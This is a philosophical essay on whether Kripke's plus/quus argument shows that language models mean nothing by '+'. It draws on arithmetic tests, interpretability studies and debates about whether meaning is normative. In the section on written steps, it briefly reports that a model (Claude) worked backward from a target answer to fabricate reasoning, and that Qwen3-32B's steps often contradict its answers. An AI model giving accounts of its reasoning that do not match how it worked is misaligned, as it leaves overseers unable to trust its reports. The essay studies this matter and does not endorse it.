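Edward Stabler, who attended one of Kripke's talks, argued in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) that the standard account of physical computation can avoid Kripke's criticism without becoming circular. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, discusses Stabler's simplest example, a conductor that receives voltage pulses at one end and sends out the same number at the other. According to Stabler, the conductor computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives, and physical laws guarantee that its output would match its input for any number of pulses if it satisfied conditions of normal operation for long enough.

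Ramos-Díaz supposes that the conductor can't carry more than ten pulses, and he compares identity with "quidentity", a function that returns numbers up to ten unchanged and returns 0 for anything larger. On a planet where people cared about quidentity, this conductor would be excellent equipment, and one that carried eleven pulses would need repair. Ramos-Díaz agrees with Buechner that Stabler, by using the word "normal", already assumes that the conductor is there to compute identity.

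That is a little unfair to Stabler, who could describe normal conditions in purely physical terms, such as a copper wire being below a certain temperature. It would then be a physical fact that the wire carries a hundred pulses under those conditions, but it is also a physical fact that it carries only ten under its actual conditions. Stabler needs a reason why the first fact, rather than the second, determines what the wire computes, and he can't answer that the first fact makes it the identity function.

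### The complete table for a language model

With a language model, one can at least say exactly what the dispositions are. Once training is over and the weights are fixed, the probabilities of the next token depend only on the text so far. The vocabulary is finite, and so is the context, the stretch of text that the model can take in at once. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the context has room for $n$, the number of possible contexts is

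$$V + V^2 + \dots + V^n.$$

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 100,000 tokens has about $10^{500{,}000}$ possible contexts. A table listing the probability of every next token for each context would not fit in the universe, but the model's weights determine every entry in it.

The table, the temperature setting and the random numbers that the program draws together determine what the model will print. Suppose that after "68 + 57 =" the answer "125" has a probability of 98 per cent and "115" has 1 per cent. Suppose also that when the model adds two particular forty-digit numbers, its most probable answer has one digit wrong. If "+" means addition here, "115" is an error whenever the model prints it, and so is the forty-digit answer. But the table lists only probabilities and doesn't mark which answers are errors.

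One could try to add that column by treating every improbable answer as an error. This works for "115" but not for the forty-digit sum, where the model's most probable answer is false and the true answer would count as an error. The sceptic will suggest that "+" in this model's output stands for whatever function its most probable answers follow. On that interpretation, the model errs only when sampling happens to produce an improbable answer. The same problem arises with the person who thinks that 6 + 5 is 10, and the complete table does not solve it.

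Finitude works slightly differently for a model than for a person, because an engineer can test a model on longer numbers than those in its training data, while nobody can find out what a woman with a planet-sized brain would say. Such tests are possible only while the numbers fit in the model's context. Engineers can enlarge the context in more than one way, and the resulting models may give different answers. So there is no fact about what the original model would output with a larger context until someone specifies how to enlarge it. Connecting the model to a calculator doesn't solve the problem, because the same question arises about what makes the calculator add.

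Barman, Naim and Asher discuss the appeal to dispositions in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They note that a transformer trains on a finite set of types of context, and that we can think of this training as giving it a disposition to use each token with a certain probability. Their sceptic asks what justifies assuming that new cases will follow the pattern of the training data. That is partly a question about evidence, so more testing would help answer it. Kripke's question is harder to settle, because someone could still ask it after seeing the complete table of the model's outputs.

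The printed string "68 + 57 = 115" is a false equation in ordinary arithmetical notation, and the argument does not show otherwise. The problem is whether anything about the model itself makes "+" stand for addition, either in what the model means by its output or in the internal states that produce it.

### Whether designers or users set the standard

A calculator's designers want it to do one fairly specific thing. The people who build a language model want something much more general, and what they want changes during training. At first they want it to predict text. If the text is a child's homework that reads "6 + 5 = 10, 6 + 6 = 11, 6 + 7 =", a model that continues with "12" has predicted well, even though the sum is wrong. Later, when the engineers fine-tune the model to give true and helpful answers, they want it to avoid wrong sums unless somebody asks for them.

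*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* bases the standard on the designers' wish for true answers. A thermostat has no intentions, but its display can still be true because people designed it to show the temperature. The article claims the same holds for a language model. It also accepts the consequence that an accidental duplicate of the model, which amounts to Kripke's machine from the sky, would produce no truths, even though its strings would be the same.

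The designers' wish for true answers is not enough to make "+" mean addition. If "+" stood for a function that gives 115 for 68 and 57, then "68 + 57 = 115" would be true and the designers would have no complaint. They must also want the model's symbols to mean what they mean in ordinary arithmetic, and no doubt they do. But then the symbols get their meaning from people's use of them, and the mechanism inside the model affects only how often it prints something true.

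Users could supply the standard instead. A man who asks a chatbot for the total of his restaurant bill wants the sum, so "115" is a mistake for his purposes whatever the engineers intended. A novelist who asks for the homework of a child who can't add wants the sums to be wrong. Whether an output is an error would then depend on who asked for it and why, just as a knife too blunt for surgery may be fine for butter. But the output would have only derived meaning, which depends on what the user's request means, and the sceptic will ask what makes that request one for the sum and not the quum.

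### Ross's conclusion that thought is not physical

In his footnote, Kripke considers a human being as a physical object and asks which program she runs, and in particular whether she computes plus or quus. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, answers that a merely physical object would compute neither. He concludes that people are not merely physical objects, because they do add.

Ross argues that some thinking has one definite form that excludes every incompatible form, whereas no physical process does. When someone squares 4, she does something that would give the square of any number, although she will only ever square a few. In his better example, which comes from logic, an argument of the form "if p then q; p; therefore q" is valid because no argument of that form has true premises and a false conclusion. Reasoning that fitted this form no better than it fitted some unreliable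 one would not be valid.

Ross uses Kripke's functions to support his claim about physical processes. Whatever a machine does also fits a function that differs from addition only after the machine has worn out. He concludes that the machine carries out neither function in the full sense and so never really adds. In his words, "The machine adds the way puppets walk." On his view, a machine can still give people correct sums without adding.

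Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, agrees that no physical features of a computer determine whether it adds or quadds, however many outputs it produces. He also holds that the grasp of abstract concepts is immaterial. Ramos-Díaz argues that either people can follow definite rules of logic and mathematics and not everything is physical, or everything is physical and nobody can follow such rules. He says that accepting the second option means losing mathematics and, with it, science.

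Ross expects a physicalist to say that people only simulate addition too. He replies that to deny that we add, we must have in mind exactly what adding is, and this is already a definite thought of the kind physicalists can't explain. This reply works well against someone who says that no thought is definite, but poorly against a physicalist who agrees that people add and thinks the facts that make this true are outside the adder's head, in her upbringing or her dealings with other people. Ramos-Díaz says that his argument applies to physical surroundings as well, but his detailed case concerns what a single device can do.

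It is also unclear how thoughts being immaterial would help. The sceptic never limited the facts about the woman to physical ones. If she has an immaterial mind, he can ask what makes its present state a grasp of addition and not of quaddition. Ross has to reply that such a state is definite by nature. A physicalist may then ask why a brain state could not be definite by nature too.

### Whether brains are any better off

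Most people who deny that language models mean anything don't want to deny that thought is physical. They therefore have to be careful with Kripke's argument, since it seems to apply to humans as well.

1. Nothing in a model's mechanism or dispositions makes it mean addition by "+" rather than quaddition.
2. Nothing in a human brain's mechanism or dispositions does so either, because brains are also finite, make errors and break down.
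3. So if the first point shows that models mean nothing by "+", the second shows that people mean nothing by it.
4. But people do mean something by "+".

The quus argument applies to people as well as to models, so it doesn't show that models mean nothing. This parity doesn't prove that any model means addition, and a critic can still say that people have something that models lack. But the critic then has to say what it is and why it matters, because the case against models depends on that difference rather than on the quus argument.

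The critic can't simply say that a model gets its standard from its designers. In a note, Ramos-Díaz considers the reply that designers' minds are physical too, so their standard would also have to come from somewhere else. He stops the regress by holding that the human mind is immaterial. Without that claim, the appeal to design favours the machine, since a language model, unlike a brain, has designers who wanted it to get sums right.

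Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the relevant difference is that models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions. This may be correct, but it needs its own defence, because Kripke's sceptic questions intentions just as he questions words, and will ask what makes the woman's intention an intention to add. If some further fact answers him, the critic has to show that no such fact holds for models.

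Conscious experience is another candidate. Burgess argues that a functional account of the mind leaves out what experiences feel like, and that this omission also affects its account of meaning. People who fill in a long customs form in a language they don't know tend to become puzzled, even distressed. If meaning is connected to feelings in this way, an account that omits feelings will get meaning wrong. A critic who thinks models feel nothing could use this argument against them. But Burgess accepts that meaning has no feeling of its own, and the woman's feelings didn't settle whether she meant plus or quus. So experience is at most something a speaker must have in addition to whatever makes her meaning definite.

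Another possible reply is that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state that nothing else explains. Kripke admitted that this reply may in a sense be irrefutable, but he called it desperate. It does not explain how a state of a finite mind can cover infinitely many sums, or how people know so easily that they are in that state. It also provides no test for whether a model is in it.

David Lewis's idea that some classes and functions are more natural than others offers a way to answer the sceptic without finding a difference between people and machines. Burgess compares it to cutting a diamond, where a few light taps split the crystal because it already has planes where it breaks easily. Similarly, the few sums that anyone does might be enough to pick out addition, if addition follows a real division in the world and quaddition doesn't. Burgess says he can only stare at this in disbelief.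 But if Lewis's idea did work for people, it ought to work for a model whose sums come just as close to addition.

In Kripke's solution, a community checks whether its members' answers agree with its own. Barman, Naim and Asher think that this separates speakers from models, because other people keep correcting a speaker for as long as she talks to them, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. Outside tests, though, users correct chatbots every day. A correction enters the context and changes what the model prints next, but it leaves the weights unchanged unless engineers later train on the conversation.

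## What experiments on arithmetic show about which function a model computes

An engineer who suspects that a model's "+" stands for something other than addition can test the model on sums much longer than those in its training data and examine how it calculates them internally. Kripke's sceptic lets people cite any fact, so he has to accept both kinds of evidence.

### Sums longer than the training examples

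Barman, Naim and Asher gave six small models extra training on 50,000 sums each, using numbers up to a fixed length, and then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct at those lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
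| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Two of the models performed poorly even on numbers of the lengths they were trained on. The other four did much better at those lengths, but they failed almost completely once the numbers were three or four digits longer.

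Barman, Naim and Asher argue that a model that had learned the rule for addition would also add longer numbers correctly, or at least get worse gradually as the numbers grew. They say the plus and quus problem predicts a collapse in accuracy if the model has only learned patterns in its training data.

But the quus argument doesn't imply that performance will collapse. The woman in Kripke's story answers 68 + 57 correctly, and the sceptic still asks what she meant. Someone who meant quus wouldn't collapse either, since she would confidently answer 5 every time. A sudden failure is also compatible with adding. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds correctly up to its limit and then shows an error, and we don't conclude that its plus key means something other than addition.

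Part of the difficulty seems to be keeping track of which column each digit belongs in. When the researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B with an explicit marker for each digit's column, its accuracy on numbers three or four digits too long rose from 0 to 34.2 per cent. The markers contain no instructions for adding or carrying. The researchers acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate the ability to represent a long number from the ability to add it.

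The collapse shows that the model would not give the correct sum for every pair of numbers. This is a problem for a simple dispositional account, which says that the model means addition because it would. A defender of the account could reply that the column markers removed an obstacle and revealed a disposition to add. But the model had to train with the markers, so one could equally say that it acquired a new disposition, and the accuracy figures are consistent with both descriptions.

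If a model had given the right answer to thousands of random 1,000-digit sums, this would have been strong evidence against any rival function that usually differs from addition at that length, but no evidence against one that differs only from a million digits upwards.

These figures are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. The largest model in the paper is Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024. The Qwen3 models did the word problems and written sums below with their step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off, and no model could use a calculator or run code. According to the paper, tools might extend the range, but a system that passes long sums to a calculator can get them right without the language model doing the addition.

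### Formulas and written steps

The same researchers tested whether ten models could state a rule and then apply it, using 214 pairs of word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the second, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model had to write a general formula for the first problem, here $(a-b-c)d$, and then use its own formula to solve the second.

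Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B answered 90.2 and 91.6 per cent of the second problems correctly when asked directly, and 72.0 and 86.9 per cent when using their own formulas. The researchers then raised the largest quantity in each second problem to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5 per cent, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent. The formulas were about as good as before, because the first problems had not changed. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas and applied 181 of them correctly to the ordinary numbers, but only 90 to the larger ones.

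Qwen3-32B may know the rule and make slips in the arithmetic, but a correct formula can't establish that. The formula contains a minus sign, and the sceptic can ask what the sign stands for, just as he asked what the woman meant by "count".

Another test put a complete procedure for addition in the prompt. The model had to add the last digit of each number and any carry, write down the resulting digit, drop the last digits, and repeat until no digits were left. Qwen3-32B gave the right sum for 90 per cent of pairs of five-digit numbers and 39 per cent of pairs of 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to zero.

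Qwen3-32B often wrote down wrong steps even when its answer was right. At five digits, only 24 of its 90 correct sums had correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, it dropped the last digits properly but wrote 0 as the result of every column. These steps lead to 100000, but on the next line it printed the correct answer, 96460. Across all the lengths tested, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the number its steps produced.

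So the steps in that response fit one function and the final answer fits another. Written steps are a poor record of how a model reaches its answer in other cases too. Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes a calculation in which the company's model Claude started from the number it was supposed to reach and produced steps that led there.

### How models add two-digit numbers

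The calculation takes place in the model's vectors. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tried to work out how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B perform it. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively.

They found that the model's vector for a number $a$ is close to

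$$C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

where $C$ is a matrix that stays the same for every number. Each cosine and sine together place the number on a dial with $T$ marks, while the first entry places it along a line. On the ten-mark dial, for example, 68 is at 8. To add 57, the model seems to move on seven places, past the top of the dial, to 5, which is the last digit of 125. It does the same on the other dials.

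| Marks on the dial | 68 | 57 | Their sum | Where 125 belongs | Where 5 belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 68 | 57 | 25 | 25 | 5 |

The answer 125 fits all four dials, but so does 25, so the model needs more information about size to tell them apart, which the line could supply. The quus answer, 5, happens to fit the first three dials but not the last.

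Other researchers describe similar mechanisms. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* explains 6 + 8 as a set of separate small sums on circles. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked in Llama 3.1 8B for counterparts to what Anthropic researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path works out the last digit of a sum while another estimates the sum's size. It found some neurons that track the last digit and others that track the tens digit.

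A model might not use a pattern found in its vectors, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J does. They ran the model on one sum, then ran it again with the first number changed, replacing the changed number's vector with the original number's during the second run. If this makes the original answer more probable, the model must use the information in that vector. Putting back the actual vector raised the raw score of the original answer by up to 8.3 points. A vector rebuilt from the formula above raised it by up to 7.2, compared with 3.1 for one rebuilt from ordinary powers of $a$. When they fitted the formula to the numbers in a shuffled order, the rebuilt vectors had no such effect. Removing the dials and the line from the vectors harmed the model's addition about as much as removing the vectors altogether.

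This is good evidence that the model uses the dials, but it doesn't show exactly how the model combines two positions into a third. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses trigonometric identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, but they could not isolate that step.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined 28 neurons in the eighteenth layer of Llama-3.1-8B that help to compute sums. The model uses the same machinery for weekdays, months and the 24-hour clock. When asked what comes four months after October, it apparently adds 4 to 10, as it does for 10 + 4, but the correct answer is "February" rather than "14". When the researchers tried to push the model's answers towards chosen targets, they had to multiply their intervention by ten, which suggests that the features they changed may not fully control what later layers do. Which function the model's answers follow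 therefore also depends on what the rest of the network does with the neurons' result.

### What the mechanism rules out

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that claims about what a model understands are claims about its internal organisation. On this view, to say a model understands addition is to predict that investigating its workings would give us reason to trust its sums. One of the paper's examples is a small network that first memorised the sums it trained on and later replaced the memorised sums with a compact mechanism for adding.

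Such findings favour addition over some rivals. A model that computed quus would need some part that reacts when a number reaches 57, and none of these studies reports one. The models' answers already rule out that version of quus, but examining their internals could also count against versions that switch at a number nobody has tested.

The dials suggest a rival to addition that is harder to dismiss. Suppose that a model adds on a dial with 200 marks, returning to 0 after 199. The largest sum in Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiment is 99 + 99 = 198, so this function agrees with addition on all 10,000 of their problems. These models already use dials, so the function isn't an artificial invention like quus. Testing the model on 150 + 150 could rule out a dial with 200 marks, but not one with 2,000. How the model adds small numbers also tells us little about how it adds larger ones. GPT-J represents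 three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, and some other models split every number into separate digits, so they need additional steps to combine them.

Even at the right lengths, a model can have the relevant information and still get sums wrong. In an ordinary version of Llama-3.2-1B with extra training on addition, Barman, Naim and Asher could read the last digit of the sum from the model's vectors only 12.7 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. A different kind of training raised this to 84.8 per cent, but the model still got only 26.7 per cent of sums right when the numbers were one or two digits too long, and 0.1 per cent when they were three or four digits too long.

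GPT-J gets 1,950 of the 10,000 sums wrong, and Kantamneni and Tegmark used only sums it gets right when they replaced its vectors. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it means that they used addition to sort the model's answers into right and wrong before they described how it adds. Jeff Buechner's circularity problem arises here too, because they decided which outputs were breakdowns by assuming that the model was supposed to add.

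They also report that Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked at the same three models but concluded that the models rely on a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons rather than a definite algorithm. Perhaps both descriptions are true, and the rules of thumb together do what the dials describe. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives a reason not to infer too much from the dials. It found that models can represent numbers in similar ways and still differ in how they use them, and that for short sums, chance partly determines which representation a model ends up with.

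### Thousands of explanations of one small network

Disagreements like this might disappear if researchers could examine a model completely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

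A network can compute XOR in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It can also check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true. The researchers wanted to know whether the network's workings would show which method it used.

The researchers first searched for parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. They found 85, then tried to interpret each neuron in them as a simple logical operation, such as "and" or "or". On average, each part had about 536 interpretations that fitted its activity perfectly, making 45,543 explanations in all. They also started from two methods of computing XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each. Both methods fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

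As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but not to one. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, though they say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each do the work of those layers.

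On all 45,543 explanations, the network computes XOR. They differ only in how it does so, so the result doesn't directly show that there is no fact about which function a network computes. XOR has only four possible pairs of inputs, so two methods that give the same output for all four compute the same function. Addition has infinitely many, so two explanations of how a model adds numbers below 100 could both fit everything inside the model and still describe procedures that give different answers for larger numbers, as addition and the 200-mark dial do.

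The researchers also deliberately excluded one source of rival interpretations. A neuron's activity is a quantity, and someone has to decide which range of it counts as 1 and which as 0. They fixed this by convention to avoid counting trivial variants. But if we swap 0 and 1 everywhere, including in the inputs and outputs, the same network no longer computes XOR but the function that gives 1 when its two inputs are the same. The swap is harmless for an engineer, who already knows what the inputs stand for, but nothing in the network makes one labelling more correct than the other.

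### Maps that do the work themselves

To say that a network carries out the steps of an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, which translates the network's vectors into the algorithm's variables. The map is a little like the dictionary that Quine's linguist compiles. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if there is no limit on the map's complexity.

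One of their experiments uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm checks whether the second sentence begins with the first name or the second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a model follows this algorithm, the researchers replace the value of the algorithm's one intermediate step with the value from a different sentence. They make the corresponding change to the model's vectors and check whether the model and the algorithm still give the same answer.

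With a flexible enough map, the algorithm and the model agreed 100 per cent of the time, even when the model was untrained and had random weights. The algorithm could also be matched to small trained models that can't do the task. In a model with 410 million weights, which began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, the most flexible map gave nearly perfect agreement from the start. A model with random weights doesn't follow the algorithm, so the agreement must come from the map.

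Sutter and colleagues also prove that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to a network if there is no limit on the map between them. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task and that every layer preserves the differences between inputs. The theorem doesn't show that an addition network can be matched to a subtraction algorithm, because it only covers algorithms that give the same answers as the network on the inputs in question. As with XOR, the rival algorithms have to agree about those inputs but may differ about everything else.

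### Whether simplicity picks out a fact

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which in this study amount to rotating or reflecting the space of vectors. With that restriction, the random models no longer match the algorithm. Agreement instead rises during training, roughly as the model learns the task. Researchers can also test whether a map still works on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on names they had not used to fit the maps, agreement was low.

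There is a good reason to prefer simple maps. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector it receives, so information that a weighted sum can extract is directly available to the rest of the model. Information that takes a separate eight-layer network to extract may not be. If so, restricting the maps to simple ones helps to identify which information the model actually uses, which is a causal fact about the model.

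Restricting the maps to linear ones is still not a complete answer. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour linear maps here but say they can't formally justify the choice. Even linear maps sometimes agree with the algorithm more often than the model gets the answer right, so some of the agreement may come from the maps rather than the model. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't always leave only one in their networks, and they ask whether one should really reject an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

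Suppose researchers overcame all this and agreed on the best description of what happens inside GPT-J. The description would have to cover the 1,950 wrong sums as well as the 8,050 right ones, because the same weights produce both. "It adds" is much simpler than a function that reproduces every wrong answer, but less accurate. Someone who prefers it has to decide how much inaccuracy to accept for simplicity, and so which answers to treat as errors. A complete causal account would explain why GPT-J gives each wrong answer, perhaps by finding noise in one of the dials, but we can call those answers errors only if we already take addition as the standard.

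## Whether correct use implies an ought

An engineer who marks "68 + 57 = 115" as an error may mean only that the equation is false. She may also mean that whoever wrote it should have written 125. Kripke thought that what people mean has consequences for what they should write, and that no account in terms of dispositions could explain this. This objection is separate from the objections that dispositions are finite and that people can be disposed to make mistakes.

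### Will and should

According to Kripke, the dispositional account misdescribes the relation between what the woman means by "plus" and her answer to 68 + 57. She can mean addition and still answer 115 because she is tired, or 130 because she wants to overcharge a customer. He thought that if she means addition, she should answer 125. In his words, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive."

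The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the sceptic's challenge into two demands. A fact that answers him must make it true that the woman meant addition rather than quus, and must determine how she ought to use the word. Suppose a neuroscientist found a disposition in her that matched addition for every pair of numbers and explained away all her slips. That would meet the first demand, but Kripke could still object that a disposition concerns only what she will say.

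If this objection works against dispositions, it also works against causal and functional accounts of a model's outputs. The history of the name "Madrid" and the process that trained a model also seem to be facts about what happened, not about what anyone should say. One could then reject these accounts without examining any of them.

### From "green" to an obligation

The best-known argument for Kripke's claim comes from Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*. If "green" means green, he wrote, it follows immediately that the word applies correctly only to green things, and this implies a whole set of normative truths about how a speaker uses it. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, two critics of the argument who co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, set it out as two conditionals. For any speaker S and any thing x:

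1. If "green" means green for S, then it is correct for S to apply "green" to x if and only if x is green.
2. If "green" means green for S, then S ought to apply "green" to x if and only if x is green.

In this sense, applying the word "green" means saying that something is green. Someone who asks whether the door is green doesn't apply the word to the door.

Almost everyone accepts the first conditional, since a word that could not be true or false of anything would not be a meaningful predicate. The second only replaces "it is correct for S to" with "S ought to". The dispute is over the premise needed to derive the second from the first, that S ought to apply a word to a thing if and only if it is correct to do so. Hattiangadi calls the two conditionals Correctness and Prescriptivity, and accepts only Correctness. *Meaning is Normative* (2012) defends Prescriptivity against her.

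Boghossian doesn't accept the second conditional. In 1989 he called the normativity of meaning "a new name" for the familiar fact that words have conditions of correct use, and he has since noticed that some readers think he supports normativity while others think he opposes it. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, he explains that to call a use correct is to evaluate it by a standard, as one might evaluate a dance performance. He counts this as a kind of normativity, but it doesn't imply that anyone ought to use words correctly. For example, someone who means addition by "+" and wants to mislead an audience ought to say something incorrect.

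### The case against the step

Glüer and Wikforss argue that "correct" can be used non-normatively. A newspaper can sort a minister's statements into true and false without telling her which ones to make. Similarly, the meaning of "green" determines which uses of the word are true of their objects. If someone calls a red door green, what she says is false, but it takes a further argument to show that she has broken a rule of language.

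Some normativists, such as Allan Gibbard and Daniel Whiting, answer that correctness is normative by definition. Dictionaries don't support them, since they list both normative and non-normative uses of "correct". A better answer starts from Gideon Rosen's distinction between being correct and having the feature that makes something correct. We can describe which notes a pianist played, and in what order, without evaluating her playing. When we call her performance of the *Moonlight* Sonata correct, we add that those are the notes that make such a performance correct. Perhaps truth is likewise the feature that makes a use of "green" correct, and being correct is something more than being true.

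The normative and non-normative ideas of correctness classify exactly the same uses of "green" as correct and incorrect. Glüer and Wikforss therefore ask what purpose the normative idea serves. A theory of meaning has to specify which things "green" is true of and how this contributes to the truth of whole sentences. The non-normative idea is enough for that, so the normativist has to find some other part of the theory that needs an ought.

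Hattiangadi attributes the oughts to what speakers want. If you want to tell the truth about a green door, you ought to call it green, and if you want people to understand you, you ought to use words as they do. Facts about the weather have the same sort of consequence. If it is raining and you want to stay dry, you ought to take an umbrella, but that doesn't make the fact that it is raining normative.

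Normativists usually reply that the duty is real but weak, as in the case of the prisoner who lies to her captors. Hattiangadi answers that even a weak duty doesn't disappear because nobody cares about it. Suppose a bored man asks a bored colleague what colour the new carpets are, and she says "green" without remembering or caring. If he doesn't care either, it is hard to see what duty she has broken. Whiting says she has still broken a duty, though not a serious one. Claudine Verheggen, who does not simply oppose normativity, replies that such a speaker relies on what the word means, so its meaning gives no ground for criticising her.

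Verheggen does think meaning differs from the weather. She holds that if a person intends to say something meaningful, correctness conditions always require something of her, whatever else she wants, much as the rules of chess require you to move the king and rook in a certain way if you want to castle. This seems too strong. A liar intends to say something meaningful, and she knows from the meanings of her words which sentence would be true, but she uses that knowledge only to avoid saying that sentence.

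A more technical objection is that nobody could satisfy the second conditional, on which a speaker ought to apply "green" to a thing if that thing is green. A single forest has more green leaves than anyone could call green in a lifetime. If people can only have duties that they are able to carry out, nobody has a duty to apply "green" to every green thing.

### Permissions and conditional duties

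Whiting first proposed to drop half of the condition, so that a speaker ought to apply "green" to a thing only if it is green. Hattiangadi and Krister Bykvist pointed out that this can be read as forbidding nothing. "You ought to tip the waiter only if he was polite" can mean that you don't have to tip a rude waiter, rather than that you must not. In Whiting's later version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a speaker may apply "green" to green things and ought not to apply it to anything else, unless some weightier consideration applies. This version demands nothing impossible, because speakers don't have to use every permission and can obey the prohibition by keeping quiet.

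Another repair makes the duty cover the whole conditional "if you mean green by 'green', you apply the word to green things", rather than just its second half. You can then comply either by using the word correctly or by ceasing to mean green by it. Alan Millar similarly holds that people who use a word with a certain meaning join a practice and commit themselves to its rules. This doesn't mean they ought to follow those rules, because they may have good reason to leave the practice instead.

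Stating the norm as a permission or a conditional duty avoids the objection about impossible demands, but it doesn't supply the missing premise. A normativist needs as much argument to get from "correct" to "may" as to get to "ought". The case of the woman who guessed at the carpets is also a problem for Whiting's prohibition.

Andrei Buleandra's *Normativity and correctness* (2008) argues that Hattiangadi misreads her opponents, including Kripke and Millar, as claiming that one must speak truthfully in order to speak meaningfully. Their norm may instead be that one ought to use words in accordance with their meaning, which differs from using them truly. A woman who sees a red door in bad light and calls it green is wrong about the door but has chosen the right word for what she believes. A man who calls a castle "arcane" because he thinks the word means ancient has chosen the wrong word,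 even if his belief about the castle is true.

This is a real distinction, and teachers and copy editors rely on it. But one can also explain the man's mistake without a norm that comes from meaning alone. If he wants people to understand him, he ought to say "ancient". If he always uses "arcane" this way and doesn't care what other people mean by it, one could say that it means "ancient" when he says it.

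The distinction is also harder to draw for a model. When a person writes "68 + 57 = 115", we can ask whether she got the sum wrong or worked out 125 and wrote the wrong numeral. The answer depends on what she believed when she wrote it. For a model, it would depend on whether some internal state had the content that the sum is 125, and we can't determine that from the printed string.

### Gibbard's oughts of acceptance

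In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), Gibbard holds that a claim about what a word means is a claim about which sentences one ought to accept. His account doesn't rely on the word "correct". He thinks, for example, that the meaning of "nothing" implies that one ought not to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white.

Gibbard takes his "ought" from the philosopher A. C. Ewing. It applies regardless of the consequences of holding a belief and the limits of our reasoning, so it doesn't depend on what anyone wants. If a demon were going to blow up the world unless you believed both that snow is white and that nothing is white, you would have an excellent practical reason to believe both, but in Ewing's sense you still ought not to.

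Boghossian grants that one ought not to believe both things, but says that this norm comes from belief rather than meaning. We ought to believe what our evidence supports, and in a broad sense of "evidence" we have conclusive evidence that the two can't both be true. We can also hope for or desire the same content, and different norms, if any, apply to those attitudes. Gibbard tries to connect belief to language by treating belief as accepting a sentence of one's own language. But infants and many animals have beliefs without language, and a person who looks around a room forms many beliefs without putting them into words.

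Gibbard also thinks that oughts of the right kind imply facts about meaning. Alex Byrne objected that people's religion might require them to apply "green" to all and only green things, and that this alone would not show that the word means green. Gibbard therefore needs to pick out the oughts that concern meaning without relying on the idea of meaning.

Even if Gibbard is right, his theory doesn't help Kripke refute dispositional accounts. Gibbard says that the concept of meaning is normative, but that the property it picks out may be entirely natural. On his view, someone who says that a model's "Madrid" means Madrid takes a position on which sentences one ought to accept, but a fact about causes or training could still make her right.

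### Ginsborg's sense of what is appropriate

Hannah Ginsborg looks for an ought that is simpler than any rule. A child might recite "2, 4, 6, 8", continue with "10", and feel that this is how to go on, although she couldn't state a rule and has no idea of adding two. Ginsborg calls this attitude primitively normative, because a speaker can have it before she understands any rule, concept or meaning.

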